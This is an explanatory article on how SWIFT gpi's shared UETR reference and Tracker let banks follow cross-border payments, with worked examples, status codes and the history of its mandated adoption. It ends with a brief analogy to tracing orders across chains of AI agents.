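# SWIFT gpi payment tracking: how banks came to share one view of a payment, and what it suggests for chains of AI agents

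## How does a payment cross several banks, and why could no one follow it?

SWIFT gpi (global payments innovation) is a service that lets the banks handling a cross-border payment see where the payment is and learn when the recipient has the money. SWIFT (the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication) is a bank-owned cooperative based in Belgium, and banks use its network to send one another payment instructions. SWIFT launched gpi in January 2017. Before then, a bank that sent money abroad through other banks had no easy way to find out what had happened to the money.

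### Messages and money

A bank can pay directly into a foreign country if it has an account there, either with the central bank or with the recipient's bank. Few banks have accounts everywhere, so most rely on one another. The Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, a body of central banks, describes this arrangement in *Correspondent banking* (2016). One bank, the correspondent, holds deposits for other banks and makes payments on their behalf. Two banks often provide this service to each other, each in its own currency.

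Take a firm in country A that owes 10,000 dollars to a supplier in country C. The firm banks with bank A, the originating bank. The supplier banks with bank C, the beneficiary bank. Banks A and C hold no accounts with each other, but both keep dollars at bank B, which acts as the intermediary. Following the committee's diagram, and leaving fees aside for now, the payment takes eight steps:

1. Bank A takes 10,000 dollars off the firm's account.
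2. Bank A reduces its own record of what it holds at bank B by the same sum.
3. Bank A sends bank B a message with the instruction to pay.
4. Bank B debits bank A's account.
5. Bank B credits bank C's account.
6. Bank B sends bank C a message about the payment.
7. Bank C raises its own record of what it holds at bank B.
8. Bank C credits the supplier.

Six of these steps are accounting entries and two are messages. Only information travels from country A to country C. At the end, the firm has less money at bank A, the supplier has more at bank C, and 10,000 dollars of deposits at bank B have changed owner.

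SWIFT handles steps 3 and 6. It does not hold funds or manage accounts for customers, according to its 2019 brochure *Delivering the future of cross-border payments*. So the last step, which the firm and the supplier care about most, is an entry inside bank C, which the bank could make without sending a message to anyone.

In a common variation, bank C has no account at bank B, but bank B can pay it through a domestic payment system that both belong to. That system then replaces steps 5 to 7. Many of these systems developed their own communication networks and data formats, so part of the route may not run over SWIFT.

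In *SWIFT gpi data indicate drivers of fast cross-border payments*, Nilsson, Bouther and colleagues (2022) studied some 20 million payments from September and October 2020 and found just over one intermediary on average. Fewer than one payment in a hundred had three or more. All of these payments went through gpi, and banks may have used other routes for payments outside it. The findings suggest that payments were hard to follow even when they involved only three banks, the sender's, the recipient's and one intermediary.

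### The MT 103

For decades the message in steps 3 and 6 was usually an MT 103, in which one bank tells another to pay a customer. Banks have since switched to ISO 20022, a newer structured standard, and SWIFT has announced that the change is complete for cross-border payments. But gpi began with the MT 103, and most of the problems it addressed are easiest to see there.

An MT 103 is a form with numbered fields. *Austraclear SWIFT Messaging*, a guide from the Australian exchange operator ASX, lists several. Field 32A holds the date, the currency and the amount that the two banks will settle between themselves. Field 70 holds remittance information, which is text, such as an invoice number, that explains what the payment is for. Field 20 holds the sender's reference, which the sender assigns to identify the message.

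In that last definition, the "sender" is the bank that sends this particular message, not the firm that started the payment, and the reference identifies the message, not the payment. When bank B has processed bank A's MT 103, it writes a new MT 103 to bank C and gives it a new reference. BankPulse's *How To Track Payment By UETR*, a customer guide and not an official source, warns that the reference number is different at every bank in the chain.

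The amount also changes along the way. By market practice, each intermediary typically deducts a fee from a payment sent by MT 103, according to the Committee on Payments and Market Infrastructures, so the supplier receives less than the firm sent. A charge code in the message specifies whether the sender (OUR), the recipient (BEN) or both (SHA, for shared) should bear the costs. The code does not always determine who pays, because some countries' clearing systems do not support every code.

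With invented references and fees, the three banks' records of the example payment might look like this:

| Bank | Reference on the instruction it received | Reference it assigned | Dollars in | Dollars out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (originating) | none from another bank | A-4471 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| B (intermediary) | A-4471 | B-90216 | 10,000 | 9,985 |
| C (beneficiary) | B-90216 | C-0358 | 9,985 | 9,975 |

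Only Bank B can connect the first row with the last, because it saw both references. The records at Banks A and C share neither a reference nor an amount, so those banks have to match the payment using names, an approximate date and whatever remittance text came through intact. A person can often do this, but a computer matching thousands of payments a day will have more trouble. So will the supplier's bookkeeper, who is looking for a credit of 10,000 dollars when a different amount arrived.

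### When the instruction and the money part ways

The chain just described uses the serial method, in which instruction and settlement go together from one bank to the next. A second method, the cover method, separates them. Bank A sends the MT 103 directly to bank C. At the same time, it sends bank B a different message, an MT 202 COV, telling it to move 10,000 dollars to bank C's account. This second payment "covers" the first.

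Bank C learns of the payment at once, whereas under the serial method it learns only after every intermediary has finished. It also receives bank A's own reference. But bank A needs an authorisation to exchange SWIFT messages with bank C, and bank C must match the instruction from bank A with the money from bank B.

If the money is late, bank C can make the supplier wait, or it can credit the supplier first and trust that the funds will come. The committee notes that competition may push banks to pay early, especially for large corporate customers. If bank B then stops the cover payment over a compliance concern, bank C has paid out money it never received and must try to reverse the credit. SWIFT (2018), in an overview of the gpi services, acknowledged that banks receiving cover payments could not always credit customers on time because of trouble with tracking and reconciliation. It also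 reported that banks sometimes took fees out of cover payments, although the committee had described the market practice as deducting nothing from them.

An older and more serious defect of the cover method was that intermediaries could not screen the firm and the supplier against sanctions lists. Until 2009, banks sent the cover as a plain MT 202, a message for transfers between banks that had no room for detailed information on the two customers. An intermediary might not even have known that the transfer was for a customer's payment. SWIFT, the banks and the authorities then developed the MT 202 COV, which repeats the customer details from the MT 103. This works only if the originating bank uses the right message and fills it in correctly. If bank A sends a plain MT 202 instead, by mistake or on purpose, bank B sees an ordinary transfer between banks and has no sign that anything is missing.

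### What each bank could see

Under either method, bank A knew that it had debited the firm and sent an instruction. *Cross-Border Interbank Payments and Settlements* (2018), by the Bank of Canada, Bank of England and Monetary Authority of Singapore, reports that the originating bank could vouch only for its own stage and could not follow the payment once the next bank had it. Bank A often did not know which banks would be involved, because the correspondents chose the onward route. For the same reason, it could not tell the firm the total cost in advance.

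The central banks said the root cause was that the banks' shared messaging network had no standardised way for them to notify one another of a payment's status. The older service also did not include confirmation that the beneficiary bank had credited the customer. If bank A heard nothing for three days, it could not tell whether the supplier had had the money since the first afternoon or the payment was still in a queue at bank B.

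A payment could be delayed at many points. Each bank in the chain checks the payment against sanctions lists, works out its own fees and makes its accounting entries. If an automated check flags a name, an employee has to look at it and perhaps ask for more information. Someone may have to correct missing or badly formatted details by hand. Instructions that arrive after a bank's cut-off time wait until the next working day, and a payment can get stuck in one country until the central bank's settlement system there opens. A payment could therefore be late for a good reason that the bank holding it knew and the customer's own bank did not.

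### An inquiry before gpi

Suppose the supplier has been waiting for a week and calls bank C, which finds nothing in its records. Since the firm's bank used the serial method, bank C can conclude only that no instruction has reached it yet. According to SWIFT, the beneficiary bank in such cases first had to ask its counterparty whether anyone had initiated the payment. If so, the initiating bank sent an inquiry along the chain of correspondents to find out where the payment was, and the answer came back the same way.

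In the example, bank C asks bank A about the payment. Bank A finds it under A-4471 and writes to bank B, quoting that number. Somebody at bank B looks it up and finds that the sanctions check matched the supplier's name to a similar one on a list, and that bank B has been waiting for the supplier's full address. Bank B tells bank A, and bank A tells bank C, which can then explain the delay to the supplier. Learning the reason takes four messages between banks, and somebody still has to provide the address. If bank B had already passed the payment to another intermediary, it would have had to ask that bank, and each further bank in the chain would have added another question and answer.

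Much of this work was manual. SWIFT's *Cracking the case* (2020) described investigators exchanging emails and phone calls with everyone in the chain. In the same article, Laurent Collinot of Société Générale, a French bank, blamed free-format messages, which staff had to read and handle by hand. At BNY Mellon, an American bank, investigators queried the next party in the chain. SWIFT reported that replies often took several days and that whole investigations took days or even weeks.

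SWIFT was selling a remedy when it wrote these accounts, so one might discount them a little. The central banks agree on the substance, although four commercial banks contributed to their study, so it is not a wholly outside view. They list the cost of manual tracking among the main burdens on commercial banks, and cite a McKinsey estimate that a cross-border payment through correspondents cost an American bank 25 to 35 dollars on average in 2016, more than ten times the cost of a domestic one. Reconciliation, investigation and repair made up 9 per cent of that, or roughly two to three dollars a payment. By SWIFT's own account, very few payments needed an investigation, and if so, the few that did must have been expensive.

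### The four promises of gpi

At the end of 2015 SWIFT announced its answer, a service called gpi, which left the accounts and correspondent relationships unchanged and added a rulebook for the banks that joined. SWIFT's *Major banks around the world take action* (2016) lists four promises to corporate customers: same-day use of funds, transparent and predictable fees, end-to-end tracking, and the transfer of rich payment information. By 2018 SWIFT had defined the last promise more precisely, as remittance information that reaches the beneficiary's bank unaltered, and it counted "same day" in the receiving bank's time zone. Tracking relies on the UETR, a reference that stays the same on every message about a payment, and the Tracker, a central database to which the banks report.

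Some of the same difficulty arises with AI agents, which are AI systems that take actions, such as ordering or paying, on behalf of a person or organisation. One firm's agent may place an order with a supplier's agent, which books transport through a third company's agent. If each firm keeps only its own log, under its own reference numbers, a customer who asks why the goods never came is in much the same position as the supplier who called bank C.

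## How does one reference let every bank see the same payment?

The three banks in the example each gave the payment their own reference, and only bank B could connect the three. Under gpi the banks keep those references and add a shared one, the UETR (unique end-to-end transaction reference). Bank A puts it on the first message, and each later bank copies it onto the next. The Tracker files its information about the payment under the UETR, drawing on the messages and on reports the banks send in. A bank in the chain can then look the payment up without writing to the others.

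### The format

SWIFT's October 2018 guide, *How payment market infrastructures can support gpi payments*, gives this example of a UETR: eb6305c9-1f7f-49de-aed0-16487c27b42d. Its 36 characters are 32 lower-case hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f) and four hyphens, which separate the digits into groups of 8, 4, 4, 4 and 12. This is a common format in computing, the universally unique identifier (UUID). SWIFT chose version 4, in which the digits are random except that the third group always starts with 4 and the fourth with 8, 9, a or b.

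Because the characters are random, any bank's computer can make a UETR without a central office handing out numbers. Two banks are very unlikely to make the same one, since the format allows about 5.3 × 10³⁶ different references (30 free characters with 16 possible values each, and one with four). If banks had issued a trillion of them, the chance that any two matched would be about one in ten trillion, provided the software picked the characters randomly. A UETR contains no date, bank or customer, so nobody can learn anything about the payment from the reference alone.

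In gpi's first two years, the first gpi bank in the chain created the UETR. Since November 2018 the originating bank has created it, whether or not that bank belongs to gpi. Some large companies wanted to create the reference themselves to avoid having to match it with their own records later. In a pilot that SWIFT began in 2018, the company put a UETR in its order to the bank, and the bank copied it into the MT 103. Citi's reference guide *ISO 20022* describes the UETR as created by the payer.

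### Where the reference sits and who must copy it

The sender's own reference is in the body of an MT 103, but the UETR goes into field 121, in a header that SWIFT calls block 3. SWIFT's *MT Standards Release 2018* sets out the rules for copying it:

- If a bank acts as an intermediary and the message it received has a UETR, it must pass that UETR on unchanged.
- If a bank sends a cover payment by MT 202 COV, it must use the UETR of the customer payment that the money is for.
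- In all other cases the bank must use a new UETR.

The network rejects any payment message without a UETR and returns it to the sending bank, according to SWIFT's *What are UETRs and are you ready to process them?* (2018). To help banks with old payment systems, SWIFT also required the software that connects a bank to the network to add a random UETR if the bank's own system had not supplied one.

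Software that adds a missing UETR can cause a problem at an intermediary. Suppose bank B's payment system drops the incoming UETR. The connecting software adds a new one, and the network accepts the message because it has a UETR in the right format. The Tracker would then hold two records, one that stops at bank B and another that seems to start there. Checking that the field is filled cannot catch this mistake, so the method depends on each intermediary's system copying 36 characters correctly.

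Field 111, in the same header, holds a three-digit code for a gpi service, such as 001 for a customer payment. A gpi bank that receives a payment with code 001 must follow the gpi rules, which include passing the payment on immediately and reporting its fees. Only gpi members may send field 111, so a bank outside gpi must copy the UETR but leave out field 111. A payment can therefore keep the same UETR along the whole chain but lose its gpi treatment partway.

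In ISO 20022, the successor to the MT 103 is the pacs.008 message, and a J.P. Morgan sample of it contains three references. The first identifies a single instruction from one bank to the next, like field 20 in the MT 103. The second, the end-to-end identification, is the payer's own reference, and in the sample it reads "NOTPROVIDED". The third is the UETR, which has its own element.

According to Citi's guide, banks must also pass on the payer's end-to-end identification unchanged. It could not replace the UETR, because payers don't have to supply it and two payers may well choose the same text. In the sample, the gpi marker is the code G001, under "service level". G001 is also a status code with a separate meaning.

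### What the Tracker reads and what banks must report

Whenever a bank sends a payment message over SWIFT, the Tracker extracts some of its contents. *Payment Tracking*, a guide for programmers from the payments company Corpay, shows a sample entry for an MT 103 from October 2022. The entry lists the sending and receiving banks, the sender's own reference for the message, a status code and two timestamps eleven seconds apart, one for the network's acknowledgement to the sender and one for receipt of the message.

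An onward message also shows that the bank has passed the payment on. Oracle's *Outbound gCCT Confirmations*, a manual for bank payment software, explains that the Tracker therefore generates that status without a report from the bank.

A bank that receives a payment may credit the customer, reject the payment, hold it, or send it on by another network. None of these actions produces another MT 103 on FIN, the SWIFT service for MT messages. SWIFT's *Unlocking payment confirmations for all* therefore requires a report on every MT 103 received on FIN that does not immediately lead to another one there. Bank C, at the end of the chain, must always report, while bank B need not if it passes the payment straight on over FIN.

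SWIFT's *Universal confirmations* lists the ways to do it:

- Staff can enter the outcome on a screen.
- The bank's software can update the Tracker directly through an API, a connection between programs.
- The bank can export a file from its payment system, for instance at the end of the day, and its SWIFT software turns each line into an update.
- The bank can send an MT 199, a message between banks, to the Tracker's own address. SWIFT advised banks to leave this route before November 2025, after which it would get no new functions.
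- The bank can send a newer ISO 20022 message, trck.001.

The choice affects how current the record is. If a bank exports a file each evening, a credit it made to a customer in the morning may not appear in the Tracker until that night. Members of gpi must report by the end of their day if they have neither passed a payment on nor credited it. Under the general rule, other banks have had two business days to report since November 2020.

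### The status codes

A report contains the UETR, a time and a status code. SWIFT's 2018 *Observer Insights Frequently Asked Questions* gives the original codes. In June of that year, the SWIFT gpi Experts group's *Change Request for the update of an External Code Set* proposed versions that begin with G, so that other users of ISO 20022 could adopt them. The table lists the older code first.

| 2018 code | Later code | Meaning | Will the same bank report again? |
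|---|---|---|---|
| ACSC | ACCC | The bank has credited the recipient | No |
| none listed | ACSP/G000 | The bank has passed the payment on, and tracking continues | No |
| ACSP/001 | ACSP/G001 | The bank has passed the payment on to a bank or system outside the gpi arrangements | No |
| ACSP/002 | ACSP/G002 | The bank may not be able to confirm the credit today | Yes |
| ACSP/003 | ACSP/G003 | The bank has asked the recipient for documents | Yes |
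| ACSP/004 | ACSP/G004 | The bank is waiting for the cover payment | Yes |
| RJCT | RJCT | The bank has rejected the payment | No |

ACSP marks a payment still in progress, and the code after the slash gives the detail. G005 and G006 mean that the payment has reached the beneficiary bank, with and without the gpi service level respectively.

A payment can stay in progress for reasons that have little to do with the banks' efficiency. SWIFT noted that banks in South Africa had to contact the recipient before booking any cross-border payment, and the recipient had more than ten days to answer. Many payments to that country therefore stayed at status ACSP/003 for a long time.

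ACSP/001 could also apply to a payment between two gpi members. Each member lists in a gpi directory the currencies and routes for which it offers the service, and a payment in an unlisted currency counted as having left gpi even though the receiving bank was a member.

### The example payment in the Tracker

In this version of the example, the firm's 10,000 dollars goes through the same three banks with a UETR, 3f8a1c52-7b0e-4d69-9a24-c5e810f7b36d. The reference and the times, fees and statuses below are invented. Banks A, B and C all belong to gpi, the sender and recipient share the costs, and bank B again has trouble with a sanctions check.

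| Time (UTC) | What happens | Source of the Tracker's entry | The record afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:00 | Bank A sends bank B an MT 103 for 10,000 dollars | Bank A's message | ACSP/G000 from bank A; the payment is at bank B |
| Mon 09:02 | Bank B's sanctions check flags the supplier's name | None | No change |
| Mon 16:30 | Bank B reports a delay | Bank B's report | ACSP/G002 from bank B; the payment is still at bank B |
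| Tue 10:15 | Bank B clears the name, takes a fee of 15 dollars and sends bank C an MT 103 for 9,985 | Bank B's message | ACSP/G000 from bank B; the payment is at bank C; fees so far are 15 dollars |
| Tue 11:00 | Bank C takes a fee of 10 dollars and credits the supplier with 9,975 | None | No change |
| Tue 11:20 | Bank C confirms the credit | Bank C's report | ACCC from bank C; the supplier has 9,975 dollars; fees total 25 dollars |

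On Monday afternoon bank A learns of the delay without asking, because the Tracker forwards reports to the earlier banks in the chain. If the supplier calls bank C that evening, bank C can see that a payment is on its way and is at bank B. In 2018, according to SWIFT, the beneficiary bank could not yet see which customer an approaching payment was for, so staff would have needed the UETR from the supplier to confirm whose payment it was. The firm can get the UETR from bank A and pass it to the supplier.

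The banks can also explain to the supplier's bookkeeper why 9,975 dollars arrived instead of 10,000. Bank B lists its 15-dollar fee in the message to bank C, and bank C lists its own 10-dollar fee in the confirmation.

Two of the six events did not appear in the record when they happened. From 09:02 until 16:30 on Monday, the record showed no problem, although bank B had already stopped the payment. On Tuesday, the supplier had the money for twenty minutes before the record showed it. Each event took place inside a single bank, so SWIFT had no message from which to detect it.

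### The same payment with a cover payment

Under the cover method, bank C had to work out for itself which money from bank B matched bank A's instruction. Now bank A writes the same UETR on the MT 103 and the MT 202 COV, so the Tracker can link them. SWIFT made this a required part of gpi in November 2018.

Bank B reports on the money much as it would on a customer payment, with an MT 299 in place of an MT 199 if it uses that channel. Once it has credited bank C's account, it must confirm this to the Tracker, which passes the confirmation to bank C. Bank C must then credit the supplier immediately. With the same sanctions problem and again with invented details, the record would develop like this:

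| Time (UTC) | What happens | Customer payment | Cover payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 09:00 | Bank A sends the MT 103 to bank C and the MT 202 COV to bank B | At bank C | At bank B |
| Mon 16:30 | Bank B reports a delay | At bank C | ACSP/G002, at bank B |
| Mon 16:45 | Bank C reports that it is waiting for the money | ACSP/G004, at bank C | ACSP/G002, at bank B |
| Tue 10:15 | Bank B credits bank C's account with 10,000 dollars and confirms it | ACSP/G004, at bank C | Bank C has the money |
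| Tue 10:40 | Bank C credits the supplier with 9,990 dollars and confirms it | ACCC | Bank C has the money |

The supplier receives 15 dollars more than before because the gpi rules do not allow bank B to deduct its fee from a cover payment.

The useful entry for bank C is the one at 16:30 on Monday, because bank C can then see that the money is late before it has to decide whether to pay the supplier out of its own funds. Banks could also sign up for a notice when a customer payment seemed to have no cover payment.

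The link depends on bank A sending an MT 202 COV, because the rule about sharing a UETR is for that message. If bank A wrongly sends a plain MT 202, the ordinary rule is to use a new UETR, and the Tracker would have no reference linking the money to the customer's payment.

### The same payment with a bank outside gpi

Suppose banks A and C belong to gpi but bank B does not. In gpi's early days, the Tracker would have lost track of the payment at bank B. SWIFT's remedy, extended tracking, relies on the requirement that every bank copy field 121. Bank A's message at 09:00 and bank B's message at 10:15 the next day have the same UETR and both go over SWIFT, so the Tracker can show the payment first at bank B and then at bank C.

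The Monday afternoon entry is less certain, because bank B has not promised to move a gpi payment along or to explain a delay the same day. SWIFT's *What is a Unique End-to-end Transaction Reference (UETR)?* only recommends that banks report a payment they cannot process immediately. If bank B doesn't report the delay, bank A can see where the payment is but not that it has stopped.

Bank B must also leave out field 111, which marks a payment as gpi. Bank C therefore need not treat the payment as a gpi payment, even though it is a gpi member, but it must still report the outcome under the rule for all banks. A bank that does not belong to gpi may leave the fees out of its report.

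Some descriptions of the status code G001 do not reflect this arrangement. In the 2018 proposal, G001 meant that the payment "is not tracked" after the bank has passed it on. Payrecs' *Rejected Payment Code Definitions*, an unofficial list, gives a later definition, that the service obligations may no longer be guaranteed. This fits extended tracking better, since a payment can leave the gpi rules and remain visible. But Convera's *API Suite* (2022), the release notes of a payments company, includes a sample client status in which G001 still means that the payment cannot be tracked. A client who takes that literally may stop checking while the record is still being updated.

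### The same payment with an off-network leg

In the last variation, all three banks again belong to gpi, but bank B pays bank C through a domestic payment system. Some of these systems keep the payment on SWIFT. In 2018, SWIFT counted 56 markets whose clearing systems used its FIN Copy service, in which the UETR and field 111 travel with the message as usual.

For systems that run on other networks, SWIFT asked the operator and the local banks to agree on a place in the domestic message for the two gpi fields. Fedwire, which the American central bank runs, had such an agreement by 2018, as did the Chinese system CIPS. SWIFT's guide divides the work as follows:

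- The domestic system passes the gpi data on to the receiving bank, but it does not check whether either bank belongs to gpi and may not check the data.
- The sending gpi bank checks that the receiving bank is a member, and updates the Tracker.
- The receiving gpi bank handles the payment under the gpi rules and updates the Tracker.

A bank outside gpi that received the UETR this way was allowed to drop it, but on SWIFT's own network the bank would have had to pass it on.

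With or without such an agreement, the Tracker cannot read the domestic message, so everything after bank A's message comes from reports. Oracle's *Outbound gpi Confirmations* describes how bank software can handle a Fedwire payment. It waits until Fedwire acknowledges the message and then reports ACSP/G000 if the next bank is in gpi, or ACSP/G001 if it is not. Here is the end of the example under both conditions, with the same invented times as before:

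| Time (UTC) | What happens | Domestic message has the UETR | Domestic message has no UETR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tue 10:15 | Bank B pays bank C through the domestic system and reports it | ACSP/G000; tracking continues | ACSP/G001; no further update expected |
| Tue 11:00 | Bank C credits the supplier | No change | No change |
| Tue 11:20 | Bank C could confirm the credit | Bank C reports ACCC under the UETR | Bank C has no UETR to report under; the record stays at ACSP/G001 |

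In the last column, the supplier has the money but the record never shows it. Bank A would have to inquire the old way, although it could at least address the inquiry to bank B and say when the payment left.

If bank B does not report at all, the record ends with the message to bank B and misleadingly looks as if bank B still has the payment. SWIFT counts the receiver of the last MT 103 with a UETR as the final bank and assigns unconfirmed payments to that bank. Bank B then appears to owe a confirmation of credit for a customer it does not have.

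SWIFT's pages differ on whether bank B must report the transfer. The explainer on the UETR recommends a report when a payment leaves FIN, while the page on payment confirmations includes such transfers among the outcomes that gpi members need to report. Even a prompt report does not establish when the money moved on. SWIFT acknowledged in its 2018 answers that, for payments outside FIN, it could not tell when the next bank had received the instruction.

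### What the record leaves out

On Monday afternoon, bank A could see that the payment was at bank B and was late, but not that bank B had matched the supplier's name with one on a sanctions list, or that the match was false. ACSP/G002 gives no reason for a delay. ACSP/G003 comes closer, but for a customer payment it means that the bank has asked the recipient for documents. Neither code properly describes a case where bank B wants the supplier's address from bank A.

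The rejection code, RJCT, is even less specific. Oracle's software assigns it both when staff cancel a payment while sorting out a problem and when the bank seizes the money under sanctions. The firm might correct the details and try again after a cancellation, but it may need a lawyer after a seizure. Bank A would have to contact the bank that rejected the payment to find out which had happened.

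SWIFT also did not keep the remittance text, according to its 2018 answers. It computed one hash, a short code that changes if the text changes, from the message an intermediary received and another from the message it sent. Comparing the two shows whether bank B altered the invoice number, but nobody can recover the original from the hash. The fee record can also be ambiguous. A gpi bank that could not fill in its actual charge was supposed to enter zero, so a zero might mean either no fee or an unknown one.

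Bank C's ACCC report, which says that the supplier's account has been credited, is the most important entry and the hardest to check. SWIFT compares the UETR to a courier's tracking number, but the Tracker can't see the supplier's account the way a courier can see the parcel it scans. The entry proves only that bank C reported a credit, and its timestamp is the time bank C gave. SWIFT can check that the report has the right format and that the UETR exists.

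The Tracker can also refuse a second report. In its documentation for programmers, SWIFT tells banks not to retry if the Tracker returns an error because a payment is already final. This protects the record against duplicates, but it may also make a false confirmation hard to correct. If bank C confirms a credit it has not made, because of a software fault or because somebody picked the wrong payment, banks A and B will see a completed payment until the supplier complains.

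## How did SWIFT get almost every bank to take part?

Tracking depends on reports from banks that may gain little from it. When bank C confirms that it has credited the supplier, the benefit goes mostly to bank A and the firm, who want to know whether the money arrived. A bank that receives a few foreign payments a week could reasonably decide not to report. SWIFT dealt with this in stages over about four years. It started gpi as a voluntary scheme, then required every bank to carry the UETR, and finally required receiving banks to report what became of each payment.

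### The volunteers

gpi went live in January 2017 with its service for customer payments, and the Tracker followed in May. Any regulated financial institution on the network could join. In March 2018, SWIFT (2018) reported that more than 150 banks had signed up. SWIFT had about 11,000 customers, so this was little more than 1 per cent of them, but these banks carried over 78 per cent of its cross-border payments traffic.

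However, only about 10 per cent of that traffic was going through gpi. Part of the gap arises because a payment gets the full service only if every bank in the chain is a gpi member. If each bank had a 78 per cent chance of being a member, both banks in a two-bank chain would be members about 61 per cent of the time (0.78 × 0.78), and all the banks in a three-bank chain about 47 per cent of the time. These figures are rough because banks don't pick their partners at random, but 10 per cent is far below both, so members must have been sending many payments to one another outside gpi. Some had probably signed up without having connected their systems yet, and members could also limit the service to certain currencies and routes. On the route from the United States to China, more than a quarter of the traffic was already going through gpi.

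By the same arithmetic, even if every member had used gpi for every payment, about half of the three-bank payments would still have passed through at least one bank outside the club.

### One requirement at a time

SWIFT used its yearly Standards Release, the update to message rules that all users must adopt, to bring in the other banks.

| Date | What changed | Who had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | gpi opened for customer payments | Banks that joined |
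| May 2017 | The Tracker became available | Banks that joined |
| November 2017 | Banks had to be able to receive messages containing the gpi fields | Every bank that received an MT 103 |
| 18 November 2018 | Payment messages had to contain a UETR | Every user that sent them |
| November 2019 | Banks outside gpi could confirm payments, and SWIFT introduced a free Basic Tracker | Nobody |
| 22 November 2020 | Banks had to confirm what became of an MT 103 | Supervised financial institutions and payment system participants |
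| 1 June 2021 | Banks could see one another's record on confirmations | The same institutions |

In 2017, a bank outside gpi only had to make sure that its software could accept an MT 103 with fields 111 and 121 in the header. According to SWIFT's *An approved change that impacts all MTs 103 users*, such a bank did not have to act on the fields and was not allowed to forward them. SWIFT put sample messages on its test system that July so that banks could check their software. If bank B had been outside gpi at the time, it would have received the UETR from bank A and left it off the message to bank C.

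A year later, SWIFT reversed that rule for the UETR and required every bank to send it and pass it on. In *Standard MT Release 2018* (2018), SWIFT warned that the release would affect banks more than most. The requirement covered seven types of message, including customer payments and transfers between banks. Members of gpi could then follow a payment through a bank that had never joined gpi, as in the earlier example.

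Confirmations had to come last because banks report to the Tracker under a payment's UETR, and a bank that received a payment without one could not have reported on it. SWIFT had also run the Tracker with volunteer banks for three and a half years before thousands of other banks had to report to it.

The November 2020 rule, which SWIFT called Universal Confirmations, gives the receiving bank two business days to confirm a payment, counted from the value date, which is the settlement date written in the MT 103. As SWIFT explained it in 2019, the report must identify the bank and give the amount, the currency, and the time the bank credited or rejected the payment. gpi members still had to meet their own stricter deadlines. They also had to start confirming payments they had left out of gpi, because the rule applied to each of a bank's eight-character identification codes. A member with one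 branch in gpi and another outside it had to report for both.

SWIFT kept to this date during the first year of Covid-19. In April 2020 it postponed most of that November's other changes for a year to ease the strain on banks, especially small ones. It went ahead with securities changes that banks needed for new European regulations and, according to SWIFT's *SR 2020* (2020), with Universal Confirmations. As a concession, it waited until June 2021 to show other banks how well each bank outside gpi was complying.

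### Help for small banks

A bank that receives five foreign payments a day has little reason to rebuild its payment software to report on them. For such banks, SWIFT made the Basic Tracker, a screen where an employee can look up a payment and enter the outcome by hand. SWIFT tested it from April 2019 and released it that November, a year before confirmations became compulsory.

The Basic Tracker is free but does less than gpi, which is a paid service. According to a white paper that SWIFT commissioned from the research firm Aite Group, the free version does not show the route through intermediaries, track cover payments or let a bank stop a payment. Banks can use its search and tracking features only if they keep up with their confirmations, so a small bank gets something in return for reporting. SWIFT also presented the Basic Tracker as a first step towards gpi, which makes the banks that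 use it potential customers for the paid service.

Banks with more payments could send the Tracker a file of the day's outcomes instead, which is much less work than connecting their payment system to it directly.

Many banks buy their payment software, so they depended on their suppliers to be ready. Aite Group counted sixteen suppliers that had committed to supporting gpi and confirmations. Most of the products it listed had the function by the end of 2019, which left their customers a year to install it.

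### Why a bank cannot skip a Standards Release

Banks budget money and staff for a Standards Release every November, their suppliers update the software, and everyone switches on the same weekend. SWIFT could therefore add the UETR to work that banks had to do anyway. A bank that ignored the 2018 release would have found out at once, because the network would have returned its payment messages undelivered. SWIFT therefore didn't need to inspect banks or persuade them to comply.

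This works because the UETR is part of the message. The network checks each message before delivering it and can easily detect an empty field 121. But when a bank fails to send a confirmation, the network has no message to reject. SWIFT could have made the network hold back a bank's other messages until it reported, but that would have punished customers with unrelated payments. Instead, it added the duty to confirm to the MT 103 documentation as a usage rule, and relied on measuring banks and publishing the results.

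The UETR mandate was also unusually easy to obey. The connecting software could add a missing UETR, so a bank that had done almost nothing to prepare could still send payments. SWIFT could reject messages without a UETR because it had made sure that hardly any bank would need to send such a message.

### Who decides

SWIFT is a cooperative owned by its members, and its board makes the final decision on changes to its messages through a group of directors called the Banking Services Committee. Before that, a change has to pass through the countries where SWIFT's users are. SWIFT's *MT Development and Maintenance Processes* (2019) sets out the steps for the older MT messages:

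1. By 1 June of the year before a release, national user groups submit requests for changes. Each group represents the SWIFT users of one country. SWIFT can make requests too, but a single bank has to go through its national group.
2. A working group of experts reviews the requests. SWIFT invites the ten countries with the most traffic in the relevant type of message to nominate its members, and may add payment systems and industry groups.
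3. The Banking Services Committee endorses the working group's decisions, and settles any that the group could not.
4. The national user groups vote within five to six weeks. Each country's vote counts in proportion to its traffic over the previous twelve months.
5. If at least 60 per cent of the weighted votes agree, that decides the matter, and the committee ratifies the result. Otherwise the committee decides.
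6. SWIFT publishes the new rules, opens a test system for software suppliers in the spring and one for banks in July, and makes the change in November.

SWIFT can complete the same steps faster for urgent changes, such as those a new law requires. The committee can stop or alter a change at any point before it takes effect.

The weighting gives most of the influence to countries that send and receive a lot of payments. Abstentions do not count, so a proposal can also pass with less support than the threshold suggests. If countries with 45 per cent of the traffic vote for a change, countries with 15 per cent vote against and the rest abstain, the change has 75 per cent of the votes cast. These rules probably helped gpi, because its early members carried more than three-quarters of cross-border payments traffic. Banks do not vote themselves, but those members would have had a strong voice in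 the national groups with the most voting weight.

Small banks have less time to comment than the list might suggest. A post on Finextra, a financial technology news site, said requests went by email from SWIFT to the working groups, then to the heads of the national groups, and only then to the banks. According to the post, a working-group member said one proposal was a good idea, but there was no time to consult the national group before the vote. SWIFT set up an online forum in response but did not change the timetable.

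The UETR may not have needed a vote. Under the 2019 rules, the voting procedure does not apply to a message's header blocks, including block 3, where the UETR sits. SWIFT proposes such changes itself, and technical experts from the ten countries with the most traffic comment on them. If the same rule was already in force when SWIFT planned the 2018 release, the countries could comment on the largest step towards universal tracking but not vote it down. The confirmations rule is part of the documentation for the MT 103, which does fall under the normal voting procedure. According to SWIFT's *Updated High-Level Information*, the 2020 changes had gone through a working group and a country vote, and the board had yet to ratify them. Aite Group reported that member institutions had endorsed compulsory confirmations, but gave no vote count.

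The central banks of the G10, a group of large economies, jointly oversee SWIFT but do not run it. The National Bank of Belgium leads because SWIFT has its headquarters in Belgium. Their main concern is that the network is secure and reliable, since a long failure would hold up payments in many countries. They do not approve individual message changes, and no central bank appears in SWIFT's 2019 table of who is responsible for each step. Central banks have more direct influence through the domestic payment systems that many of them run, which have to change their own message rules in step with SWIFT's.

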